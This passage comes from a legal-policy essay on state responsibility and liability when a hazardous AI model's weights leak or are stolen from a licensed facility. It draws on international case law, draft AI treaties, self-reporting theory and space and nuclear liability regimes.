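Tribunals seldom accept this excuse. France had agreed to keep two agents on a Pacific island for their part in sinking the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*, and it relied on the excuse after removing them. The tribunal rejected the plea in 1990 because the excuse applies only when compliance is absolutely impossible, not just more difficult. It also does not cover an accident that proper care would have prevented. In 1906 rifle practice on a French warship accidentally killed an American officer whose ship was entering a Chinese harbour. The United States obtained reparation after arguing that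 the French officers should have stopped firing.

A host state pleading force majeure would struggle to call the theft of a hazardous model unforeseen. Scher has publicly warned that AI companies are unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, and the danger of theft is one reason for having permitted facilities. The state could instead argue that the attack was irresistible, but it could have kept the weights on a machine with no outside connection, required stronger guards or refused the licence. The plea would be more plausible if a foreign army stormed the building, since the commentary accepts that another state's military operations can amount to force majeure.

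Force majeure also fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct. Licensing the institute helped to create the risk, but the International Law Commission requires the state's role to be substantial, and does not bar the plea if the state contributed unwittingly and in good faith to an event it could not foresee. A state that carefully decided to license a useful model might therefore still be able to plead force majeure, but one that licensed it after inspectors had reported broken locks almost certainly could not.

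The other exception is for a state that has assumed the risk. The commentary requires the assumption to be unequivocal and directed towards the states to which the obligation is owed. A's licence is addressed to the institute, not to C, so licensing a model that A knows to be dangerous is probably not enough. The argument that A assumed the risk would be much stronger if A had registered the model with a treaty body and undertaken there to keep it secure whatever happened. Drafters who wanted to rule out force majeure could have each host state declare, when it registers a model, that it assumes the risk of theft.

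A might also claim that the other parties had consented to its facility. But under the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), consent covers only acts within its limits, so permission to keep a model would not excuse losing it. A could also plead necessity for a late notice, arguing that it needed secrecy to catch the thief. It would have to show that silence was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states left unwarned. Necessity is unavailable to a state that contributed to the situation, so a host state with poor security could hardly use it.

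### Theft by another state

Suppose that the intelligence service of a fourth country, State D, or hackers acting on D's instructions, stole the weights from A's institute. The theft would be D's own conduct. D would be in breach if it was a party to an agreement that forbade it to hold such a model. Without such an agreement, D's position is less clear, because states have long spied on each other and disagree about when an intrusion into foreign computers violates sovereignty.

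D's responsibility for the theft would not absolve A. A state can be responsible for failing to prevent another state's conduct, or the harm from it. The ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn of mines that, according to the commentary, a third state had laid. C could therefore bring a claim against D for the theft and against A for poor security. A would also have a claim against D.

Bribery could make A's position worse. If D paid an employee of a state laboratory to copy the weights, the employee's conduct might be attributable to A as well. The International Law Commission considered a similar situation and thought that the state whose official took the bribe would hardly be responsible towards the state that paid it, but might be responsible towards a third party, here C. If the employee worked for a private institute, the conduct would not be attributable to A, and C would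 have to show that A had supervised the institute badly.

Proof would be the main obstacle. A tribunal needs to identify with reasonable certainty who acted and how they were connected with the state. Intelligence services work hard to hide both, and A would have a motive to blame one, because a leak looks less avoidable if the thieves were spies. A tribunal should therefore ask A for evidence of how sophisticated the theft was, and should still consider whether ordinary precautions would have stopped it.

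### Four versions of the hypothetical leak

The result in the invented case depends on what the parties promised. Suppose their agreement requires each party to take all reasonable measures to prevent leaks from its facilities, inspect each facility once a year, and notify a central body within 24 hours of having grounds to suspect a leak. Suppose the agreement also forbids the parties themselves to publish hazardous models.

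| Version of the leak | Conduct that C can hold against A | Has A broken the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of a state laboratory uploads the model by mistake | The upload itself | Yes, because A has published the model |
| Thieves defeat good security at a private institute that A inspected properly | A's licensing and supervision | No |
| A private institute leaves the weights poorly protected, and A's inspectors have not visited for two years | A's missing inspections and weak enforcement | Yes on inspections, and probably on prevention if the copy came from the institute |
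| A learns of the leak on 1 March and tells nobody until after the attack on 1 July | A's silence | Yes, from 2 March |

Attribution matters even when a duty of care applies, as the state laboratory's mistake shows. A ban on publishing covers the state's own acts, and the employee's publication counts as A's act, so A breaches the ban however good its safety rules were. If an employee of a private institute made the same mistake, the publication would not be A's act, and C would have to prove that A had failed in its supervision. Even a leak from a state laboratory would not be A's breach if outsiders defeated sound security there, because A would have published nothing and would have taken reasonable care.

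In the second version, the leak is an accident. C could challenge this by pointing to warnings A should have noticed, such as a recent theft at a similar institute, or to the choice of the university in B as a recipient. A would want to show its records of the decision, because without them a tribunal would have only A's word that it had considered the risk.

In the third version, A broke the duty to inspect, and C can establish this from the dates alone. A breach of the duty to prevent leaks is harder to establish, because the file might have come from the university. In that case, A's neglect of the institute's locks would not have contributed to the leak, though C could still ask whether A had vetted the university. The inference against A would be strong if only the institute held the version that leaked, or if the file carried the institute's mark. B would answer separately for its supervision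 of the university. C could not treat the two governments as jointly at fault merely because the file must have leaked from either the institute or the university.

C's simplest claim is that A gave notice too late. To prove the breach, C would not have to show that an earlier warning would have saved its patients, although that question would affect compensation. Even without the agreement, C could argue from Corfu Channel that a government that knows of a grave danger originating on its territory must warn those at risk. Albania had less than two hours to warn the British ships in that case, while A had four months. No court has applied the principle to a copied file, but under general law this argument would be stronger than a claim about the institute's security.

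The position changes if the institute hid the leak from A's government. Under general law, the private institute's silence is not attributed to A, and A does not breach its duty to warn others if it neither knew nor should have known of the leak. But the parties can agree otherwise. If they agree that the 24 hours run from when the institute first suspects a leak, A accepts the risk that the institute will keep quiet, and A is late even if its ministers first learn of the leak from the news.

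## Should an agreement treat a leak as an accident or a breach?

Governments drafting an agreement can write their own rule on whether a leak is a breach instead of accepting the one in general international law. Their choice will affect what other states may lawfully do to the host state and whether the host state reports the leak.

### What depends on the label

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may take to make another state comply with the law. For example, State C might suspend a treaty under which it shares scientific data with State A. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), C may do this only if A has committed a wrongful act. If the leak was an accident, C would breach the treaty by suspending it, though it could still respond in unfriendly but lawful ways, such as ending voluntary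 research projects. No court has to approve a countermeasure in advance, so C bears the risk of misjudging whether A committed a wrongful act.

C must first call on A to meet its obligations, then announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once if its rights need urgent protection. The measure must be proportionate to the injury and end once A has complied. C may use it to obtain compliance but not to punish. Since nobody can retrieve leaked weights, C would mainly use countermeasures to get information A was still withholding or compensation A owed.

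Sanctions by a treaty body usually depend on a violation too. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council must determine that a party violated the agreement before penalising it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus. Either country could therefore block a finding about a leak from its own laboratory, so whether a leak counts as an accident or a breach would matter more for the other parties. Miotti proposes no such council. Parties to his treaty would report suspected dangerous systems to the UN Security Council and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

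Whether a leak is treated as an accident or a breach matters least for the facility's licence, because a host state can suspend the licence even after an accident while it investigates. Aviation authorities similarly sometimes ground a type of aircraft after a crash before anyone has established fault.

### Whether a leak could justify force

The MIRI draft's Protective Actions are the most serious consequence in either draft. They include cyber sabotage of AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is engaged in, or about to begin, "activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI" in violation of the draft's main articles. The draft defines ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The action must be necessary and proportionate,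 and the party must try other measures first except in an emergency.

An ordinary leak would not meet these conditions. A host state that loses a hacking model is not trying to build a superintelligence, and the draft has no article on leaks that the state could violate. However, if AI development breaks the draft's training limits without authorisation, the draft requires the parties to assume that its aim is superintelligence.

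That presumption could make a leak dangerous for the host state. If the leaked file came from a secret training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, other parties could presume that the host state was trying to build a superintelligence, much as the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk were evidence of a prohibited weapons programme. The presumption could also apply to whoever obtained the weights, if they trained the model further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Based on estimates by Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that much training in about ten weeks. Another state might then strike the building that held those chips, which could be in a country with no connection to the leak.

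The procedure offers little protection against mistakes. A party may act on its own judgement, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. Scher and colleagues base these actions on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many states deny that this right covers threats that are not yet imminent. Countermeasures under general international law cannot involve force. An agreement on hazardous research models could reduce the danger by stating that neither a leak nor a notice of one is, by itself, evidence of an attempt to build a superintelligence.

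### Four ways to write the rule

The simplest rule would make every leak a breach. The host state decides whether to license a facility, which models it may hold and who may receive copies. It also gains from the research, so it can reasonably bear the risk. A tribunal would only have to establish that a copy got out and where it came from, without reading secret inspection reports or deciding how strong the facility's security should have been. Governments would also think harder before licensing facilities they didn't need. The rule's main fault is that it treats a government that took every precaution the same as one that took none, so other states would learn little from a finding of breach about whether to trust the host state. A hostile intelligence service could even put a rival state in breach by stealing a model from one of its facilities.

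Under a fault rule, a leak is a breach only if the host state failed to take due care. This is close to general law, and due care is something a government can honestly promise. Governments that fear foreign spies would be more willing to sign, and a finding of breach would mean the host state had done something wrong. But the injured state would have to prove carelessness from records that the host state holds and may have classified, so a government that kept poor records might do better in court than one that fully recorded its mistakes.

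Drafters could reverse the burden of proof by presuming a breach unless the host state proves that it took care. Governments would know in advance what they had to show, which would give them a reason to keep inspection reports, access logs and minutes of licensing decisions. A government might have to choose between revealing its security measures and losing the case, though independent experts could examine the records in private. It could also present thorough records for a laboratory that was badly run. In the invented case, the copy could have come from A's institute or from the university in State B. If the presumption applied only to the state whose copy leaked, neither state would have to prove anything. Drafters could avoid this by requiring every state that held the leaked version to prove that it took care.

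Alternatively, an agreement could treat the leak as an accident and failure to report it as the breach. Many countries' traffic laws work similarly: a driver who leaves the scene of a collision commits an offence even if someone else caused it. A government cannot prevent every theft, but it can nearly always report one, and a tribunal can easily establish whether it did so on time. Silence also does avoidable harm, because other countries lose time they could have used to fix their software. Officials would have less to fear from reporting a leak if the report didn't expose their government to a finding of breach. However, a government could leave weights on an unprotected server and commit no breach if it reported the theft on time.

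### When a government gains by reporting

The answer depends largely on how each rule would affect a government that has discovered a leak nobody else knows about. Suppose the government would lose 100 units by reporting the leak. If it concealed the leak, it would lose 250 if others found out and nothing if they did not. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the average loss from concealment is 250 × *p*, so the government loses less by reporting only if the chance of discovery exceeds 40 per cent. A safe harbour that cut the loss from reporting to 20 would lower this threshold to 8 per cent.

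| Situation | Cost of reporting | Cost of discovered concealment | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | 100 | 250 | 40 per cent |
| Safe harbour that removes most of the cost | 20 | 250 | 8 per cent |
| Safe harbour that removes only treaty sanctions worth 40 | 60 | 250 | 24 per cent |
| No safe harbour, but a much heavier penalty for concealment | 100 | 1,250 | 8 per cent |
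| No safe harbour, and ministers who count only half the cost of later discovery | 100 | 125 | 80 per cent |

These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the government knows the chance of discovery, cares only about the average loss and decides as a single body. It also assumes that other states believe the report and that an undiscovered leak does the government no harm. A government that dreaded a scandal, or feared an attack on its own hospitals, would report even if discovery were less likely. Ministers who expected to leave office before anyone found out would be less likely to report.

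A treaty can also protect a country that reports a problem only from the consequences the treaty controls. South Africa broke no rule by reporting the Omicron variant, but other countries still responded with travel bans that harmed it. The MIRI draft does not provide even this limited protection. A party that discovers an illegal training run must stop it and report it, but gets nothing in return under the draft.

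### What the theory of self-reporting adds

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses the same choice for people who cause harm under ordinary law. In its model, an authority examines people with probability *p*, and anyone it catches pays a sanction *s*. A person who confesses pays a smaller sum *r*. Confessing is worthwhile if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*, and the 40 per cent threshold comes from this calculation.

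A law can reward confession without weakening deterrence. If the penalty for those who confess equals the full penalty multiplied by the probability of being caught, a wrongdoer expects to pay the same amount as under a law with no reward. The same people then commit the harmful act, but the authority saves the expense of investigating those who confess. This also holds for accidental harm, such as a discharge of pollution that a firm took precautions to prevent.

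The size of the discount therefore affects both reporting and security. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, a government that conceals a leak expects to pay 50. A safe harbour that set the cost of reporting at 50 would make reporting just worthwhile and leave the government with as much reason to guard the weights as before. If the cost of reporting fell to 20, the government would have less reason to spend on security, because a measure that made a leak ten percentage points less likely would be worth 2 to it instead of 5.

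Leaks differ from Kaplow and Shavell's model in two ways. They count the savings from not examining people who confess, but a treaty body would have to examine most reports of leaks in case the host state had given the AI model away. In their model, though, confession does nothing to reduce the harm, while a prompt warning about a leak can reduce it. Robert Innes (1999), in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, showed that self-reporting has an additional benefit when it leads offenders to clean up the damage. That benefit is a reason to accept a somewhat larger discount for reported leaks.

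A government learns how likely it is to be caught only after the leak. Feess and Walzl's *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* models offenders who learn more about their own chance of being caught before they decide whether to come forward. It finds that, under one simple assumption about how those chances are distributed, the best discount for coming forward shrinks as the differences between offenders grow.

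The chance of discovery would vary greatly between leaks. If the weights are already on a public network, discovery is almost certain, and the government would report even without a discount. If a spy has copied them in secret, the chance might be 5 per cent. Concealment would then cost 12.5 on average, so the government would stay silent even if reporting cost only 20. A safe harbour could therefore attract reports mainly of leaks that others were likely to discover anyway. To prevent this, drafters could refuse leniency for a notice sent after the leak had become public, unless the government could show that it had only just found out.

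Governments would report secret thefts if the chance of discovery were high enough. At 10 per cent, a government that hid a theft would lose 25 on average, so it would rather report the theft and lose 20. Inspectors could raise the chance of discovery by keeping copies of access logs outside the host state. Whistleblowers could also help. The MIRI draft would void confidentiality agreements that silence them and would have parties offer them asylum or similar protection. But it covers people who reveal violations of the international agreement or a serious risk of human extinction, and an engineer who revealed a hidden leak might be revealing neither. If failing to report a leak were a breach, the engineer would clearly qualify.

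### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation provides some of the best evidence on how people respond to a promise of leniency. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports and removing names from them.

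A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA waives only the penalty, and may still find that the pilot broke a rule.

A Danish law of 2001 required aviation staff to report incidents, protected most of those who did so from punishment, and made it an offence not to report. Danish air traffic control received more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Most of the increase came from minor events that nobody had reported before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together, which are easier to compare, rose from about 15 to more than 40.

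The chance of discovery also appears to affect reporting. *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (Tamuz 1987) found that pilots reported more incidents after the FAA introduced software that automatically detected aircraft flying too close together. Pilots who thought the FAA would learn of an incident anyway had more to gain from the promise of leniency.

All this supports leniency towards a facility's staff more strongly than leniency towards states. An engineer who uploads the wrong file is much like a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude. If the deadline for warning other states runs from the moment the engineer notices the leak, the host state needs that engineer to report it at once. A government, by contrast, cannot report anonymously, because its notice has to identify the model, and it may have rivals who would exploit the admission. The aviation figures measure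 only how much people reported, not whether leniency made them less careful.

### Separating the finding from the penalty

Drafters could borrow the American practice of recording a violation while waiving the penalty. An agreement could presume a leak is a breach unless the host state proves due care, but waive most treaty sanctions if the state reported the leak promptly and fully. Concealment would be a separate and more serious breach. The waiver would not cover deliberate transfers, and it need not reduce what the host state owes victims.

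In the invented case, A would report the leak on 1 March and later submit its inspection records and its reasons for sharing the model with the university. If these showed due care, the treaty body would record an accident. Otherwise, A would be in breach but would face extra inspections instead of trade sanctions. B would have to account for the university's conduct in the same way. The agreement could also bar countermeasures during this review. General international law already requires a state to suspend them if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both sides.

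A government that expects leniency may spend less on security, and the calculation above shows that this is a real danger if the discount is large. However, a treaty body can penalise carelessness without waiting for a leak. It can inspect facilities every year and impose sanctions, with no discount, for poor security or refused inspections. It can also deny the waiver to a state that ignored a specific warning.

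### Deliberate transfers and repeated leaks

A government could also give a model away and report it as stolen. Suppose A wants a friendly militia to have the hacking model but does not want the blame. It has a copy posted online, sends a notice the next morning and claims leniency. Neither draft treaty clearly forbids this, since a small model falls below Miotti's compute cap and the MIRI draft's ban on sharing covers only prohibited research. An agreement on hazardous research models would need its own ban on transferring them to anyone not permitted to hold them.

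A full report would reduce the value of such a transfer, because companies could fix the software weaknesses it listed before the militia attacked. If A left some out and investigators found the omission, A would lose the waiver. This protection is much weaker for a model tuned on biology, because human biological weaknesses can't be patched like software. A could also transfer the model less blatantly by choosing not to stop an intruder it knew about. The agreement should therefore treat a government that knowingly allows a theft the same way as one that hands the model over.

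Repeated leaks may reveal more about how a facility is run than a single leak does. Suppose a well-run facility has a 2 per cent chance of a leak in any year, a badly run one has a 20 per cent chance, and each year's result is independent of the others. The chance of leaks in at least three years out of five is about 1 in 13,000 for the well-run facility and 1 in 17 for the badly run one. A treaty body would have good reason to doubt a claim that leaks from one facility in three years out of five were all bad luck.

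The same count means much less for a state with many facilities. A state with 20 well-run facilities would have about a one-in-three chance of at least three leaks over five years. A single undetected spy could also cause several leaks, so the leaks might not be independent.

Under general law, a series of acts or omissions can be a breach only if the obligation defines the series as wrongful as a whole, so drafters would have to specify when repeated leaks are a breach. They could, for example, treat three leaks through the same uncorrected weakness as a breach, however promptly the state reported them. A limit based on the number of leaks alone would be worse, because it would penalise the states that reported most honestly.

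### How to tell an accident from a plan

A rival may not believe the host state's report, because a government that released a model on purpose would claim to have been robbed, just as a real victim would. The report therefore needs evidence that the host state could not easily have invented. The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, with access to the site within 24 hours, but both the United States and China would have to approve each one. A host state that invited foreign inspectors without waiting for their approval would be more convincing.

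Access logs are the most useful evidence if a central body receives copies as the facility creates them. An accidental upload usually leaves ordinary traces, such as the use of an engineer's normal account and a hurried attempt to delete the file. Investigators should be more suspicious if the logs are missing only for the hours of the theft, or if a senior official had ordered an alarm switched off.

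The host state's behaviour before the leak may be even more revealing. If A's government rushed to protect its own hospitals against the model's methods just before the copy appeared, and warned nobody else, it may well have known the leak was coming. But the institute's tests would have given A a reason to fix those weaknesses anyway, so investigators would need to know who ordered the work and when.

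The contents of the leak can also help distinguish theft from a deliberate release. A government that wants someone to use the model has a reason to include instructions and supporting software, while a thief takes whatever is within reach. After the leak, a host state that was robbed would normally preserve evidence and let investigators question its staff, although embarrassment could make it uncooperative. The identity of the victims is weaker evidence. Attacks on only A's enemies would look suspicious, but anyone who downloaded a public copy could have carried them out.

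A competent intelligence service could still hide its part in a leak, and international courts require strong proof before finding that a state deliberately committed a grave wrong. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines, relying partly on a former naval officer's testimony, but the ICJ held that such a serious charge required more certainty. This is a further reason to presume a breach unless the host state proves due care. A government that had let a thief in would struggle to prove that it had taken due care, and C would not have to prove its intent.

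## Who pays for the harm

If State A proved that it took due care, it would not be in breach, but the hospitals in State C would still have damaged computers and injured patients. Under general international law, A would have to pay only if it had broken an obligation. Otherwise, C would need a rule that imposes liability without wrongdoing, usually in a treaty.

The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) treats a duty to pay for harm caused by lawful conduct as an ordinary obligation, which a rule outside the articles must create. For example, a treaty could require a state to pay for every leak from its permitted facilities, whoever was at fault. A leak might then be lawful, but refusing to pay for it would breach the treaty.

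### What a state owes after a breach

The Permanent Court of International Justice set the standard for reparation in the 1920s, in a dispute over a factory at Chorzów in Poland. A state that has broken an obligation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". It can do this through restitution, compensation and satisfaction, alone or together.

Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the breach, for example by releasing a prisoner or returning a ship. A state need not do this if it is materially impossible, or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. Nobody can fully undo a leak, because nobody can show that every copy of the file is gone. But impossibility excuses a state only from the part of restitution that is impossible, and practical difficulty is not enough. If A was in breach, C could still ask A to remove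 the copies on servers in A's territory.

Compensation covers any damage that can be valued in money. After the Corfu Channel explosions, the ICJ awarded Britain the £843,947 it had claimed from Albania. Most of this was the price of replacing one destroyer, and the rest was for damage to the other ship and for pensions, medical treatment and other costs relating to the dead and injured sailors. Albania refused to pay, and the two governments settled only in the 1990s, for about $2 million. C could similarly claim for its hospitals' computers and for emergency care, and on behalf of its patients for lost earnings and pain. It could not claim an extra sum to punish A, because compensation only makes up a loss. It might also fail to recover the salaries of the officials who handled the crisis. A tribunal refused a similar claim in the case of the *Saiga*, a wrongly arrested ship, because the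 officials had been doing their normal work.

An injured state is expected to limit its own losses. If A warned C in March and software companies had released fixes by June, C might recover less for harm to any hospital that could easily have installed the fixes but didn't.

Satisfaction addresses an affront to the state itself, which cannot be valued in money. It would matter most if A had reported a leak months late but the model had done no damage. A might then owe C an acknowledgement, an apology or an inquiry into what went wrong. In the *Rainbow Warrior* case, the tribunal awarded New Zealand no compensation but recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund to promote friendly relations between the two peoples. A thorough inquiry would probably help other states more than an apology, since their own facilities may have the same weakness.

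Compensation for a breach has no fixed ceiling, although it excludes losses that are too remote. States may agree to limit the consequences of a breach by treaty, and a government that licensed dangerous models would have a strong reason to seek such limits. Governments often pay without admitting that they owe anything, as the United States did when it agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

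### Satellites and the Cosmos 954 claim

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, however careful the state was. *Space Liability*, by Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, explains that a claimant has to prove only that the object caused the damage. For collisions in space, the claimant must also prove fault. In *The Liability of the Launching State Under the Outer Space Treaty*, Wedenig (2025) sees difficulties in applying that fault standard to spacecraft that use advanced AI.

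A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. It therefore pays for a private company's accident as well as its own, and in principle its liability is unlimited. Victims claim through their own government. If the two governments cannot agree, either can take the claim to a commission of three, with one member from each side and a third they choose together.

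An equivalent rule for hazardous research models would put the whole cost on the host state, but it would leave that state's own nationals without a claim under the rule. Perry (2025), in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*, points out that the space treaties exclude the launching state's nationals in the same way, so they must rely on national law. If the attackers had hit hospitals in A instead of C, A's patients would have to rely on A's national law.

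Canada relied on the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over its territory on 24 January 1978. Debris fell across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally. Canadian forces and nuclear officials searched until October.

Canada spent about C$13.97 million on the search and clean-up after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 crashed there, and claimed C$6,041,174.70 of it, according to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). *After the Fall*, an article in a Canadian law journal, explains that Canada left out the staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. In April 1981, more than three years after the crash, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a fifth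 of the total cost, without expressly accepting liability.

Causation is unlikely ever to be easier to prove than it was in this case. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet representatives admitted where the debris came from, yet Canada settled for half of what it claimed. That does not prove the convention is weak, since governments settle for many reasons, but C could hardly expect to recover a larger share when anyone might have uploaded the file.

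Canada claimed only the cost of finding, testing and removing the fallen debris. It argued that the debris had damaged its property by making land unfit for use, and that it had a duty to keep the harm from growing. It also complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning and had answered urgent questions only in March and May. The parties to an AI agreement would have to decide whether to pay for precautions of this kind, because after most leaks the only loss may be what other countries spend protecting themselves from an attack that never comes.

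### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear law puts the main burden on the company that runs the plant. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) traces this approach to the United States in the 1950s, where companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could cost more than they owned. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators strictly liable and required them to buy private insurance, which Tran puts at $50–65 million. A federal guarantee backed this insurance.

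The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 apply a similar design between countries. They channel liability to the operator, which means that victims claim from the operator alone and need not prove fault. The claims also go to a single country, the one where the accident happened. Tran gives three layers of money under the Paris system:

| Layer | Minimum amount |
|---|---|
| The operator's private insurance | €700 million |
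| National funds | €500 million |
| Funds from the member states together | €300 million |

The layers of compensation add up to €1.5 billion. The Vienna Convention lets each state set its own liability ceiling. Both systems also limit how long people have to claim. Under the Paris Convention, people generally have ten years to claim for property damage and, under later amendments, thirty years for injuries, because radiation can cause illness long after exposure.

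Channelling would make C's claim much simpler. A nuclear operator remains liable for material in transit. A treaty on models could similarly make the institute liable for any copy it sends to a partner. C would then not need to show whether the file came from the institute or from the university in State B.

The drawback is that a careless party can avoid paying. Germany and Austria raised a similar objection while governments were drafting the Paris Convention. If the university's poor security caused the leak, the institute would pay C for a mistake it could not have prevented. Before sending the file, the institute could protect itself by making the university promise repayment. That promise would be worth little if the university had no money, so the institute would have a reason to choose its partners carefully.

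### The 2006 principles and the Pirbright problem

No treaty covers hazardous activities in general the way these treaties cover satellites and reactors. The closest equivalent is the International Law Commission's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006). They start from the fact that an accident may cause serious loss abroad even if the state met all its obligations to prevent one. The underlying idea, stated in an earlier United Nations draft, is that the activity remains lawful but the victim should not have to bear the entire loss.

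The principles are not a treaty, and the Commission asked the UN General Assembly only to endorse them. C could cite them in negotiations, but they would not oblige A to pay. They also build on the Commission's articles on prevention, which deal with harm through physical consequences, so A would probably object that the principles don't cover a copied file. The seventh principle may be the most useful for AI. It concerns special international regimes for particular categories of hazardous activities, and hazardous research models could be one such category.

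A special regime would have to deal with facilities that several bodies share. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from Pirbright, a licensed site in England that a public institute shared with a private company. The government had licensed and regulated the work. After such a leak, a farmer with sick cattle needs to know which occupant let the virus out and whether inspectors should have noticed the danger. The government holds much of the evidence, but it has a conflict of interest, because a finding against an occupant may reflect badly on its inspections.

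Permitted facilities could easily be shared in the same way. A company might use shared computers to test a model that a public laboratory built. A treaty could avoid much of the difficulty by requiring one named licence-holder to answer for every model on the site, and giving the investigation to somebody other than the licensing ministry. The occupants could then argue about their shares of the cost after the victims had been paid.

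### What Tran would carry over to AI

Tran examines how nuclear law, vaccine programmes and financial rescues handle harm that crosses borders, and asks what a similar system for AI could borrow from them. She thinks four mechanisms might be useful: strict liability, channelling liability to one responsible party, collective compensation funds, and risk pools shared by countries. She does not propose a particular institution because she thinks politics could prevent governments from agreeing on one.

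The obstacles on her list are serious. Governments would disagree about which events count as an AI incident. Many AI products pass through several companies in different countries, so it is hard to say which one should be liable. If it is a small company, it could not pay for a disaster. High insurance requirements could shut out poorer countries, and rivalry between the United States and China would make any shared fund hard to negotiate. There is also an objection in principle to using public money, which is that companies have less reason to be careful if they keep the profits while governments cover the losses.

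Some of these difficulties are smaller for permitted facilities than for AI in general. A licence already names a responsible party, and a register would show which models the system covers. Tran also makes an exception to her objection about public money where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. That exception fits well when a state licenses someone to keep an otherwise prohibited model so that the public can learn how to control such models.

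But a research institute with thirty staff can produce a dangerous model cheaply and has few assets to pay for the harm. One possible answer is a compensation scheme like the vaccine programmes that Tran describes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, these international programmes paid people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault or win a lawsuit against the manufacturer, so victims in countries with weak courts could also claim.

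### Did the leak cause the harm?

Under strict liability, C would not have to prove that A or the institute was careless. C would still have to prove that the leak caused the harm, which is difficult with a leaked model.

A state in breach generally pays for all the consequences that are not too remote, unless someone can separate out a part that it did not cause. Suppose the attackers trained the model further on data about hospital systems, so that half of its skill came from their work. A would argue that it should pay for at most half of the damage. If nobody can separate the institute's work from the attackers', C could rely on the *Zafiro* case, in which a tribunal found that a ship's crew had done a substantial part of the damage and unknown others the rest. The tribunal held the United States liable for the whole because nobody could divide the damage, though it refused to add interest.

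A would also blame the attackers, who chose to harm the hospitals. The International Law Commission cites two cases that count against this argument. The ICJ awarded Britain its full claim against Albania, although another state appears to have laid the mines. It also held Iran fully responsible for the detention of the American embassy staff, although militant students had seized them. In both cases, the state held responsible had failed to take action that would have protected the victims.

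Some harm will still be too remote to require compensation. Tribunals have asked whether the damage was direct or foreseeable, and sometimes whether it was the kind of harm that the broken rule existed to prevent. Disruption to hospitals caused by a stolen hacking model would easily meet that last test, because the model is guarded to prevent such attacks. A fall in C's share prices after the attack probably would not. A burglary by someone who had used the model to write a convincing letter perhaps would not either, since any chatbot could have written the letter.

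The hardest objection is that the attackers could have used a public model instead. Since open-weight models improve quickly, this becomes more plausible with every month between the leak and the attack. Suppose experts estimate a 40 per cent chance that the attack would have succeeded with a public model. A tribunal that asked only whether the attack would probably have failed without the leak would award C full compensation, but it would award nothing if the estimate were 60 per cent. The entire claim could therefore depend on whether the tribunal accepted an estimate of 49 or 51 per cent.

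A tribunal could instead reduce the award in proportion, so that C recovered 60 per cent of its loss in the first example and 40 per cent in the second. This is fairer when the estimate is close to half, but the experts would still be guessing, because nobody can rerun the attack with equally skilled attackers and a different model. Investigators could at least test whether the best public model of that month could break into a copy of the hospital's network.

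Several leaks would make compensation harder to obtain. If three facilities in different countries had each lost an equally capable hacking model before July, each host state could argue that its own leak made no difference because the attackers would have used one of the other two models. If a tribunal accepted this argument from all three states, C would recover nothing, even though all three leaks had helped make the attack possible.

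When two states contribute to the same damage, each is responsible for its own conduct under general international law, and the other's responsibility does not by itself reduce its share. The victim cannot collect more than its total loss, and a state that has paid may be able to recover some of the money from the other. Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate mining under an administration that Australia had shared with two other governments. Australia settled for the full amount of the claim, and the other two later agreed to contribute.

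This does not solve C's problem in the invented case, where either A or B may have had nothing to do with the leak.

### Ways around the problem of proof

Drafters could include a presumption that the leak caused the harm. Once C showed that the attackers had used a leaked hazardous model, A and B would have to prove that the attackers' copy did not come from their facilities, or that the same damage would have happened without it. A and B have the access logs and test results, so they are better placed than C to prove what happened. The rule would sometimes make an innocent state pay. It would also help C only if investigators could identify the model the attackers had used, and careful attackers would delete it.

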